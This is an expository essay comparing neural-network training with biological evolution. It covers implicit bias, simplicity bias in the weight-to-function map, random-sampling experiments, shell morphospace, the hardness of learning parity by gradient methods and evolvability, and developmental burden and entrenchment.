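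The inert directions were much the same for different random starting weights, and even when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the correct answers. They almost disappeared when the training images were random noise. So the network's design and its inputs largely determined which directions mattered, regardless of what the network had to learn. The comparison with development requires this kind of bias, but most of the evidence comes from one very small network.

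### Mutation and selection follow the same slope

All this assumes gradient descent rather than blind mutation followed by selection. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the two are equivalent on average when mutations are small.

Their procedure adds an independent random number, with mean zero and variance σ², to every weight of a single network. It always keeps the mutation if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−sΔL), where s sets how strict the selection is. Every mutation is as likely as its mirror image, which changes each weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. For small mutations, one of the pair raises the loss and has a lower chance of surviving, so the surviving mutations lean downhill. The average change in the weights per mutation is

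−(sσ²/2)∇L(w)

This is gradient descent with a step size of sσ²/2. If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average change still points straight down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The average change in the outputs must then follow the tangent kernel too. Patterns that gradient descent reaches easily would also be easy to reach by blind mutation, because the bias comes from how the weights produce outputs. This holds only if the mutations are equally large in every direction. If some weights mutated more than others, or if weights mutated together, the covariance of the mutations would add a second bias, just as uneven mutation affects the M-matrix of a real population.

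However, the procedures differ greatly in speed. In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation has a length of about 1,000σ. Even with the strictest selection, the average progress per mutation is about 0.4σ, so nearly all of each mutation is sideways movement. A single mutating network may therefore be unable to reach a solution that gradient descent finds in a feasible number of steps.

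Grimmer objects that the rule for keeping mutations comes from physics, not population genetics, so biologists can learn little about evolution from the result. He notes that Kucharavy and colleagues reached a similar equivalence in 2023 from an established model of evolution. His criticism is fair to the procedure as a model of a population, which has many members and no such rule. But the proof does answer the narrower objection that a blind search cannot share the biases of gradient descent.

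### How far the match goes

In one respect, the kernel is closer to the M-matrix of mutational effects than to G. G describes differences among living individuals, which selection can use up and mutation can restore. The kernel describes how one network would respond to small changes in its weights, so training has no such variation to use up.

The kernel can also change as the weights change. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (2025) explains that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the patterns a network learns easily are fixed before training begins. In networks of ordinary size it usually changes, so a pattern that is hard to learn at first may become easy later. The initial kernel therefore predicts the early part of training better than the end.

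A small eigenvalue delays learning without preventing it. If only one solution fits the data and every eigenvalue stays well above zero, a long enough run will reach that solution regardless of what the network learns first. The bias can affect the final result if the run ends early, if some eigenvalues are close to zero, or if many solutions fit equally well. The analogy therefore holds only for a bias in how a network's behaviour changes from one step to the next, and where training will end cannot be predicted from the kernel alone.

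## When many solutions fit the data, what decides which one training finds?

A bias like the one in the tangent kernel can change where training ends if many solutions fit the data equally well. One equation is enough to show how:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is half the squared difference between w₁ + 2w₂ and 5. The loss is zero at every point on a straight line, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so each step of gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), and one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8). A method that always moves both weights by the same amount goes from (0, 0) to about (1.67, 1.67).

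The loss is zero each time, so the starting point and the update rule must determine where training ends. A preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss is called an *implicit bias*. In this example, gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting point. The method that moves both weights by equal amounts, when started from zero, finds the solution whose larger weight is as small as possible.

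Which solution training finds matters once the network receives new inputs. The equation amounts to one training example with the inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5. Given the inputs 1 and 0, the three trained networks would output 1, 3.4 and 1.67, and at most one of these answers can be right. A network *generalises* if it does well on inputs not in its training data.

The same situation arises in evolution if the fittest forms lie along a ridge instead of at a single peak. Suppose that all combinations of two traits on this line are equally fit. A population with equal, uncorrelated variation in both traits would evolve from (0, 0) to (1, 2). With the G-matrix used earlier for arms and legs, it would instead evolve to about (1.63, 1.69) according to Lande's equation. With a single peak, the correlation only made the population's path less direct, but with a ridge it also changes where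 the population ends up.

### Networks that memorise

Large networks can fit the same training data in a great many ways. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still learned the labels, which they could do only by memorising them, and training remained easy. They did no better than chance on new images.

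These networks could fit random labels, yet they generalised well when trained on the correct ones. Classical theory explained generalisation by limits on what a model can fit, which does not account for this result. A network that flexible can also learn the correct labels of its training images and still get new images wrong. Something other than how well the solutions fit must therefore lead training to the useful ones.

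Mathematicians know exactly which solution gradient descent approaches in one simple case, a classifier with a single layer of weights that separates two classes with a straight boundary. If one such boundary separates the training examples, many others usually do too. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

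The reason lies in the usual loss for such a classifier. For each example, it is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the classifier's output, counted as positive if the answer is right. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not move the boundary, but it raises m for every correct answer and so lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing. When m is large, an example's influence on the next step is roughly e^(−m). Suppose that m is 1 for an example near the boundary and 2 for one further away. After the weights have grown tenfold, these values are 10 and 20, and the nearer example has about 22,000 times as much influence. Training then adjusts the boundary almost entirely to suit the nearest examples. The starting point stops mattering, because the weights eventually dwarf it.

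The theorem does not cover deep networks, where the starting point can still matter a lot. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out, then on the original images with their correct labels. One network learned to label every training image correctly but classified only 56.0% of new images correctly, compared with 84.8% when it started from ordinary random weights. With other data and networks, accuracy fell by as much as 40%.

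The corrupted networks changed just enough to fit the correct labels. The network in this example moved a distance of 0.2 relative to the size of its final weights, compared with almost 1 from a random start. Plain SGD evidently does not strongly tend to leave a bad region if it can find a perfect fit there.

Adding a penalty on large weights raised the corrupted network's accuracy to 83.2%. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the training data instead raised it to 89.4%, and doing both raised it to 94.2%, almost the same as from a random start. These measures change the loss, so they work differently from an implicit bias. In the equation with two weights, a small penalty on w₁² + w₂² would bring both runs of gradient descent to about (1, 2), wherever they began. Momentum, which changes only the update rule, also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

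Training doesn't normally start from a network that has memorised random labels, and Liu and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starts tend to generalise about equally well. SGD can reach solutions that fit the training data and generalise poorly, but it seldom does so from an ordinary start, and researchers disagree about why.

### Simple functions take up more of weight space

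One answer is that training finds solutions that generalise because they are more common. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that the parameter-to-function map favours simple functions so strongly that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise.

A tiny network shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose that it has two units and four weights, a, b, c and d, each of which is either 0 or 1, and that its output for a positive input x is

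(ab + cd)x

Of the 16 settings, nine always output zero, six output x, and only one outputs 2x. Producing 2x needs both units, so it fixes all four weights. A function that needs only one unit leaves the other unit's weights partly free. The differences can be much greater in a large network. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a finding by Valle-Pérez and colleagues that the probability of drawing a function at random varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex.

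Chris Mingard, Louis and others went further in 2021, arguing that SGD finds each function about as often as one would by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit the data. On this view, gradient descent is mainly a fast way of drawing from the same distribution. The argument relies on an approximation that assumes infinitely wide layers, so it doesn't settle what real networks do. In later work, Mingard and colleagues changed the network's settings to weaken the map's bias towards simple functions, and generalisation got worse. This is better evidence that the map matters, though it doesn't show that training adds nothing.

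Other researchers think training mostly determines which solution is found. They cite results like the margin theorem, which show that gradient descent leads to particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

An experiment could test this disagreement. If the map from weights to functions mostly determines which solution training finds, networks with randomly drawn weights should generalise about as well as trained ones when both fit the same data.

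### Drawing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran this experiment, which they called "guess and check", in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, tested the network on the training images, and repeated this until a network classified them all correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and had to distinguish two kinds of image using 2 to 32 training examples. A network of this size can fit the examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the randomly drawn networks that fit them generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

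Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most of the randomly drawn networks had higher losses. But if SGD tends to find solutions with lower losses, holding the loss constant removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

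Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem, which is that starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for SGD. They make the outputs large, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The slopes then almost vanish, and training stops with the boundary still close to the examples. Peleg and Hein made 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy from the large starting weights, about the same as the 82.8% for random drawing, and 96.3% from standard starting weights. The change in scale made no difference to random drawing, because scaling a layer's weights does not alter these networks' answers.

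Guessing would give about 50%, so random drawing accounted for about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which trained networks beat chance. The map therefore contributed a lot even here, but training clearly helped too. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD on randomly drawn networks that already fitted the images, nearly all of them improved.

They could not test much larger training sets. If a network's answers were coin tosses, it would get 16 labels right once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels right once in about 4.3 billion. Real networks can do better or worse, but the number of attempts needed still grows too quickly.

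Methods from physics can estimate how many networks would fit the data without waiting for such networks to turn up by chance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that separated points arranged in spirals, and most of the solutions that fit the data did very well on new points. Entao Yang and colleagues used a related method on larger training sets in 2026. Pakman and colleagues report that typical solutions matched or beat carefully tuned SGD in many of their tests, although in one test the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

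Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of the amount of data. They studied networks that sorted images into ten classes and had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. A random walk changed a few weights at a time and avoided combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They worked out how many networks had each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it for all combinations to be equally common. Even with this method, the longest run took 645 hours.

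For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points | Errors of random solution relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 times |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 times |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 times |

In most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, which also included images of clothing, the gap shrank as the training set grew. They conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the map matters more as data accumulate.

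The shrinking gap in the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two accuracies that both rise towards 100% must eventually get closer. The random solution's errors increased relative to gradient descent's, but for clothing the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the conclusion may still be right. However, gradient descent was still at least five percentage points more accurate in every test with 600 images, and networks whose weights can take only two values may not behave like ordinary ones.

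A theorem shows that random solutions can generalise if there are enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network with W units in each of D layers, whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit n examples. Suppose that a smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, would be enough to give the right answers. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the large network's chance of an error on a new input is then at most about

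wdWD/n

The proof relies on the same kind of freedom that the tiny network above has. The small network can fit inside the large one in a vast number of ways, because many of the other weights hardly affect the output. If w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 4, the numerator is 40,000, although the large network has more than three million weights. The bound would be about 10% with 400,000 examples but far above 100% with the 16 images in Peleg and Hein's experiment, so their result does not contradict the theorem.

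The effect of a network's size is still unclear. In Peleg and Hein's tests, widening the networks helped SGD but not random drawing, while adding layers made random drawing worse. Pakman and colleagues found that typical random solutions mostly improved with width. By contrast, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified problem of filling in a table of numbers, that random drawing generalises worse in wider networks and better in deeper ones. How much the map matters relative to training probably depends on the network's design and the task.

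A network's design can even remove the bias toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues could reproduce Chiang's results with a different loss, but not with a network designed to lack this bias. The success of drawing weights at random therefore depends on how weights produce functions, not on the loss.

### Simple phenotypes arise more often too

Biologists have found a similar bias in the map from genotypes to phenotypes, and some of the same people worked on both. In 2018 Kamal Dingle, Camargo and Louis proposed a limit on how often a random input to a map can produce a given output x:

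P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K(x) is the complexity of the output x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. In theory, complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. Nobody can calculate this in general, so researchers estimate it by how far a compression program can shrink a description of x. A repeating pattern such as 010101010101 compresses better than an irregular one.

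The reasoning is similar to the argument about spare weights. Suppose a genotype is a string of zeros and ones, and a phenotype appears whenever ten particular positions have the right values, regardless of the rest. Then one genotype in 1,024 produces it. A more complex phenotype that depends on 20 positions appears in about one genotype in a million.

The formula sets only an upper limit, so complex phenotypes must be rare, but simple ones may be rare too. Dingle and colleagues expect the bias where there are many possible phenotypes, far more genotypes than phenotypes, and a fairly simple rule connecting the two. The formula also applies only to shapes and patterns, because compressing a quantity such as an animal's height gives no useful measure of complexity.

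Models of RNA, protein complexes and gene regulatory networks show this bias. Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that it helps explain why symmetrical structures are so common in biology, since symmetry makes a structure simple to describe. Selection may also favour symmetrical structures, for example because they are more stable, so their abundance alone does not show which cause is stronger. But in the models, researchers can count how often each structure arises before selection acts, which is seldom possible in real organisms.

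Mutations alter existing genotypes rather than creating new ones from scratch. The 2025 paper by Dingle and colleagues therefore tests a version of the formula that replaces K(x) with K(y|x), the extra information needed to describe the new phenotype y given the old phenotype x. Repeating a segment of the old phenotype requires little extra information, even if the segment is complicated. So a mutation can easily produce a phenotype that is simple or resembles the old one, but rarely one that is both complex and very different.

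Four of the five computer models that Dingle and colleagues used showed the expected bias, but the evidence from the fifth, a simplified model of protein folding, was doubtful. The formula rarely passed all three of their tests of how well it predicted the frequencies of particular changes. It is useful mainly when the details of the map are unknown, because knowing them makes better predictions possible.

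Evolution and neural networks do share this bias toward simplicity, but models of financial markets show it too, so sharing it is little evidence of how closely training resembles development. The bias also benefits the two differently. A preference for simple functions helps a network only if the right answer is simple, and the simplest phenotypes aren't necessarily the fittest. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, common RNA shapes kept out fitter, rarer ones, so the bias can work against adaptation.

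### Different training methods find different solutions

Randomly sampling parameters leaves out the update rule, so it can't show how much the rule matters. Two methods that train the same network on the same data have the same parameter-to-function map. If they consistently find different kinds of solution from the same starting weights, the map alone can't explain the difference.

An update rule can, for instance, favour *sparse* solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) proposes multiplying each weight's step by a power of the weight's own size, so that small weights barely move while large ones grow quickly. In the earlier equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, suppose both weights start at 0.001 and each step is multiplied by the size of the weight. If the steps are very small, training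 ends at about (0.05, 2.48), where 2w₂ supplies almost all of the 5. Ordinary gradient descent from the same point ends very close to (1, 2).

Pascanu and colleagues also trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They compared SGD and a variant of Adam with Shampoo, which accounts for how changes to one weight affect the slopes for others. In each of ten trials, all three methods started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo lost less of their performance on the earlier tasks, and the activity of their internal units varied in fewer independent ways.

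In another test, the networks learned to recognise digits one pair at a time. Those trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some ability to recognise earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and the networks were very small. The results still show that a training method can affect more than speed, since two networks that have learned a task equally well may retain different amounts of it when they learn something else.

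In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a *quasi-Newton* method, which estimates the curvature of the loss to choose the direction of each step. They trained four types of small network from 75 random starts with each method and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. The quasi-Newton method found solutions with much lower training losses, in parts of weight space that SGD did not reach, but those solutions did worse on new images. When Yu and Morozov instead stopped each run at its best performance on new images, the two methods did about equally well, but the quasi-Newton solutions were further apart and had higher losses between them.

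SGD also estimated each step from 64 images, while the quasi-Newton method used the whole training set. The noise in SGD's steps could therefore have kept it away from the deeper solutions, even if using curvature made no difference. Running the quasi-Newton method on small samples, or gradient descent on all the data, would help separate the two explanations.

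## Are there functions a network can represent but training cannot find?

Different training methods can find different solutions to the same task. Sometimes they find none, even though some setting of the network's weights would solve the task. Palaeontologists face a similar puzzle with coiled shells, since many shapes that are easy to describe have never been found.

### Empty space among the shells

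The cube of coiled shells comes from David Raup's *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems* (1966). Raup treated a shell as a tube that winds round an axis and widens as it goes. W is the factor by which the tube's distance from the axis grows in each full turn. D is the distance from the axis to the tube's inner edge, divided by the distance to its outer edge. T measures how far the tube slides along the axis as it winds, so it is zero for a flat coil and high for a tall snail. A fourth number describes the shape of the tube's opening. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* quotes a passage in which Raup assumed that the numbers are independent and that every combination is possible.

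W and D determine whether neighbouring turns touch. If the outer edge of the tube is 1 centimetre from the axis, one turn later it is W centimetres away and the inner edge is D × W centimetres away. The turns touch only if D × W is at most 1. When D is 0.5, the turns just touch if W = 2, and there is a gap if W = 3. A clam needs this gap, because its two halves could not hinge together if the turns overlapped. Most ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, had no gap, and an open coil would have been weaker and harder to move through water.

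Raup found that real species occupy separate regions and leave most of the space empty. A note on the Wolfram Science website, which accompanies Stephen Wolfram's book on simple programs, suggests instead that almost all reasonable values do occur and that Raup considered only some classes of mollusc.

How empty a morphospace looks also depends on the choice of measurements (Hutchinson 1999, *But which morphospace to choose?*). Gerber (2017), in *The geometry of morphospaces*, adds that distances in Raup's space lack their ordinary geometric meaning, so the width of a gap may mean little. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, compared 944 organisms, from bacteria to plants and animals, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The organisms filled about 0.04% of the range, but a different way of generating artificial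 shapes could change that figure.

An empty region may contain forms that would not survive, forms that no embryo can build, or forms that no lineage has had time to reach. *Evolutionary development in theoretical morphospace* (McGhee, 2006) describes the possible forms as overlapping sets. A form can exist in a given species only if it is geometrically possible, the animal can survive with it, and the species can develop it. McGhee defines developmental constraint as the boundary between the forms a species can develop and those it cannot. Because most known species meet all three conditions, finding this boundary requires other evidence.

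Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, plotted W against D for hundreds of groups of ammonoids. In each of three periods that followed a mass extinction, the ammonoids filled much the same triangle. For any two of these triangles, the overlap was 71% to 84% of the total area the two covered. The corners lie near the three shapes that Tendler and colleagues calculated to be best for using shell material efficiently, reducing drag and growing quickly, respectively, so the triangle may contain the best compromises among the three.

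This suggests that selection set the limits. The ammonoids' probable ancestors and some later ammonoids had open coils outside the triangle, which also suggests this. However, Tendler and colleagues inferred the three needs from the triangle's corners. The survivors of each extinction also inherited their ancestors' way of growing, so they might have refilled the same region even if development had set its limits.

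Ciampaglio (2002), in *Constraints on Morphology*, used extinctions to study why major new body types have become rarer over time. If development had become less flexible, variety in body form should not have recovered after an extinction removed competitors. It did recover in most of the cases studied, which came from sea lilies, their relatives and brachiopods. This is good evidence against a growing developmental limit in those groups, but it doesn't rule out a limit that was there from the start.

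Vermeij (2015), in *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, goes further and argues that selection is ultimately responsible even for limits that biologists usually attribute to development. Vermeij lists 32 kinds of organism that seem workable but are missing or very rare, such as birds that bear live young. Many forms that were out of reach early in the history of animals evolved later, so some of today's gaps may be temporary. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as selection, since Vermeij includes the death of a malformed embryo.

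A more direct approach is to work out which changes development allows. Gerber (2014) did this for trilobites, extinct sea animals with segmented bodies, in *Not all roads can be taken*. He found that the apparent range of forms differed from the range that development could readily reach, and that some changes were easier in one direction than in reverse. Gerber and Hopkins (2009) describe how this could happen. If evolution changes only the timing of growth, adults stay on their ancestors' growth path, so a distant form on that path may be easier to reach than a nearby form off it.

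Mathematicians know exactly what corresponds to development and selection in neural networks, whereas biologists lack such exact knowledge of these processes in animals. Mathematicians can therefore sometimes prove both that a network can represent a solution and that training will not find it.

### Parity

The clearest case is *parity*. A network receives a list of inputs, each on or off, and only some of them are relevant. It must output whether the number of relevant inputs that are on is odd or even. A network with a single layer of weights cannot do this task when there are two relevant inputs.

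Most tasks reward a partly correct solution. If the network had to say whether most of 101 inputs were on, ignoring one of them would rarely matter. But in a parity problem, switching any relevant input always reverses the answer. If each input is on half the time, a network that handles 99 of 100 relevant inputs perfectly and ignores the last will be right exactly half the time. We can't tell how close it is to the solution from its score or from a small change in its score.

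The examples contain enough information to identify the relevant inputs. If only inputs 3 and 8 are on and the correct answer is "odd", then exactly one of those two is relevant. Every example provides an equation like this, and slightly more examples than inputs are usually enough for a computer to solve the equations almost instantly by ordinary elimination. Parity also takes few words to describe, so a bias against complicated functions does not obviously explain why training fails to find it.

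### A small network that training cannot find

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with a single layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Such a network needs only one more hidden unit than there are relevant inputs. To see why, let s be the number of relevant inputs that are on, and write [z]₊ for z if z is positive and zero if it is not. Then

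[s]₊ − 2[s − 1]₊ + 2[s − 2]₊

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Each term is one hidden unit, and each further relevant input needs one more to continue the zigzag. Shoshani and Shamir write "even" and "odd" as 1 and −1, which takes one extra unit to supply a constant.

Their training procedure is gradient descent with random noise added to every step:

w′ = w − η∇L(w) − ξ

Here ξ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the starting weights come from the same distribution. The loss is the negative of the network's output times the correct answer, averaged over all possible inputs. It is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes parity exactly.

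The slope for a hidden unit's weights depends on whether "even" or "odd" answers are more common among the inputs that make the unit active. A unit with random weights is active for about half of all inputs, and the two answers almost cancel out among them. Let f be the average over all inputs of the correct answer, counted as zero wherever the unit is inactive. For units without a constant term, Shoshani and Shamir proved that the average of f² over random weights is less than

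6e^(−k/4)

where k is the number of relevant inputs. This limit is about 0.04 for 20 relevant inputs, 0.00002 for 50 and 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 100. In the last case, f is typically no larger than about 0.00001. Anyone who estimated it from random examples would need billions of them to tell it apart from chance.

The signal is so weak that noise dominates each step, and the weights move almost as if there were no loss. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the loss then stays extremely close to zero unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the network's width, is exponentially large in k. Their bound is too loose to be very informative for 100 relevant inputs, but it is severe for larger problems. For example, a network might have 1,000 inputs, all relevant, and 1,001 hidden units, and be trained with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.001. After 200,000 steps of ordinary size,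 its loss would almost certainly still be within 10⁻²⁴ of zero, although some choice of weights would give a loss of −1.

The proof relies on the noise and the random start, because the signal is not weak for every choice of weights. If a unit gives equal weight to 100 inputs, all relevant, the size of f is about 0.04, more than 4,000 times its typical size for random weights. Gaussian weights almost never come close to this arrangement, and Gaussian noise does not tend to push them towards it.

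The theorem also depends on the simple loss. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a network with a single hidden unit, which can do slightly better than a constant answer but cannot compute parity exactly. They have no proof for ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the choice of examples and changes with the weights. They conjecture that parity is hard for SGD in a very wide range of networks, and experiments they cite show gradient methods failing once the number of inputs is moderately large.

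### Learning from averages

Other learning algorithms have the same difficulty. In 1998 Michael Kearns introduced *statistical query* algorithms, which ask for averages over the data, such as how often the answer is "odd" when input 3 is on, and never see individual examples. They receive each average to within some error. A gradient computed over all the data is a list of such averages.

Kearns proved that any algorithm of this kind needs exponentially many queries to learn some parities. This is because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Suppose a query compares the correct answers with a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. The squares of that function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with it. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ parities,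 one for each choice of relevant inputs. If the answers to queries are accurate only to within 0.001, each query may rule out no more than a million parities, and finding the right one could take about 10²⁴ queries.

Shoshani and Shamir wanted to close two gaps in this argument. The argument allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors in real training are usually random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which might not be the one that matters. Their theorem assumes random errors and covers every sufficiently large parity, including the parity of all the inputs, but it applies to far fewer algorithms.

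Leslie Valiant's 2007 mathematical model of evolution leads to the same limit. In the model, an organism is a function that gives a response to each set of conditions, and its performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones. A mutation rule produces a limited number of variants in each generation. Selection picks one that measurably improves on the parent or, if none does, one that performs about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if some mutation rule reliably brings organisms close to any function in the class within a feasible number of generations.

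Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability in Valiant's sense is equivalent to learning from *correlational* queries, in which the learner chooses a function and is told only how well it correlates with the correct answers. Anything evolvable can be learned from such queries, because selection compares performances and every performance is such a correlation. More surprisingly, for any efficient algorithm that learns from correlational queries, there is a mutation rule that lets evolution do the same.

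Correlational queries are a kind of statistical query, so Kearns's result applies to them too. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, the class of parities is not evolvable in Valiant's sense under any efficient mutation rule. The obstacle is that fitness gives almost no indication of which mutations lead toward the target parity, whereas in Kaznatcheev's landscapes an improving mutation was always available but the path was too long.

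Gradient descent and evolution in Valiant's model therefore share a limit, because both learn only through average performance. This limit probably matters less in nature than in theory. An animal that responds correctly to most features of its surroundings usually gains something, so few biological problems are likely to resemble a large parity function.

### Making parity learnable

Whether training can find a function depends on the procedure and the starting point, so changing either can make parity learnable. Shoshani and Shamir mention a 2022 proof by Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera that noisy gradient descent can make some progress on parity when the starting weights are whole numbers and the units respond most strongly to a middle range of values.

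*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves more generally that if some efficient algorithm can learn something from examples, a network can be built that learns it through SGD. The network's layout and starting weights make it work like a computer. Each training example changes the weights to carry out part of the chosen algorithm, which for parity could be the elimination method. The builder doesn't need to know which inputs are relevant. Nobody trains networks this way in practice, since running the algorithm directly would be simpler, but the proof shows that SGD can learn parity in at least some networks.

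Their construction depends on using one example at a time. Averaging over many examples loses the information about which answer went with which inputs. For noisy gradient descent, Abbe and Sandon proved that the chance of a correct answer to a new parity question exceeds one half by at most

(J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of examples averaged in each step, and J is the total length of the gradients when the network trains on random answers. C measures how well one function in the class predicts another on average. For randomly chosen parities of 100 inputs, C is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If each step uses all the data, the 1/m term disappears and the second factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Even if J/σ were 1,000, the network would beat a coin toss by at most 0.003 percentage points. With one example per step, the second factor is about 1, so the formula no longer sets a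 useful limit.

This result holds for any starting weights, as long as the builder does not know which parity the network must learn. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem holds even for a parity known in advance, but only for random starting weights. A builder who both knew the parity and chose the weights could make the network compute it before any training.

Changing the data can also help. Suppose that each of 100 relevant inputs is on only 1% of the time. Usually only a few are on at once, and often just one, so the answer is "odd" about 57% of the time when a given relevant input is on and 43% when it is off. An irrelevant input makes no difference. Tens of thousands of examples are enough to detect the gap, so training can identify each relevant input separately, which is impossible when every input is on half the time.

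A *curriculum*, which presents training data in a planned order, could begin with such examples and then move on to evenly mixed ones. By then the network might give similar weights to all the relevant inputs, which would make the signal thousands of times stronger than at a random start. The loss would no longer be almost flat, but whether training succeeded would still depend on the network and the step size.

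Intermediate answers can help even more. Suppose the network must report the parity of the first two relevant inputs, then of the first three, and so on up to 100, and training corrects each report. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one more input, so the network has to learn 99 two-input parity problems instead of one 100-input problem. The signal for each step doesn't shrink as the full problem grows. However, to supply these answers, the trainer must already know which inputs are relevant, which the network would otherwise have to discover.

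## Does structure that forms early limit what can form later?

When a network learns the parity of 100 inputs by adding one input at a time, each answer depends on the one before. If training later changed the first answer, all the others could go wrong. Some biologists think evolution is constrained in a similar way, because a feature becomes hard to change once many others depend on it.

### Burden and entrenchment

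In the 1970s the Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl called this dependence *burden*. As Schmitt explains in *Form and Law* (2026), Riedl measured a feature's burden by how many later developmental decisions or other features depend on it. A common example is the notochord, a stiff rod that supports the bodies of some simple relatives of vertebrates. In many vertebrates the backbone takes over this job, but the embryo still builds a notochord. It sends signals that the future spinal cord and muscles need, so a mutation that removed it would damage both.

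Riedl proposed that the time a feature stays unchanged rises with the two-thirds power of its burden, so a feature with 1,000 times the burden would last 100 times as long. The formula is less precise than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as one feature before counting what depends on it.

The philosopher William Wimsatt's similar idea of *generative entrenchment* emphasizes timing more. According to *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment*, earlier events in development have more effects, and more serious ones, which makes them more entrenched. If so, embryos of different species should be most alike at the start of development.

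Fujimoto, Yamanaka and colleagues (2021) tested burden indirectly in *Measuring potential effects of the developmental burden associated with the vertebrate notochord*. No one had measured it directly at the time. They compared gene activity in embryos of turtles and chickens, whose ancestors separated about 250 million years ago. If burden had protected the notochord from change, its gene activity should have differed less between the two species than that of the surrounding tissues, but it differed as much or more. Genes involved in one of the notochord's signals were only about 1.4 times as likely as other genes to show similar activity in both species. Burden may preserve the signals that other tissues rely on without preserving the rest of the structure.

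### The most conserved stage

*Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* (Zeng and Irie, 2026) reviews evidence that embryos of related species are most alike midway through development, around when the basic body layout appears, rather than at the start. Biologists call this pattern the *developmental hourglass*.

In *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis*, Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) looked for the hourglass pattern in single cells. They used existing measurements of gene activity from 19 stages of mouse and 17 stages of zebrafish development. The two species were most alike at the stage when the neural tube, the future brain and spinal cord, begins to form. This was also true of each cell lineage they compared, such as those leading to neurons and to the outer skin.

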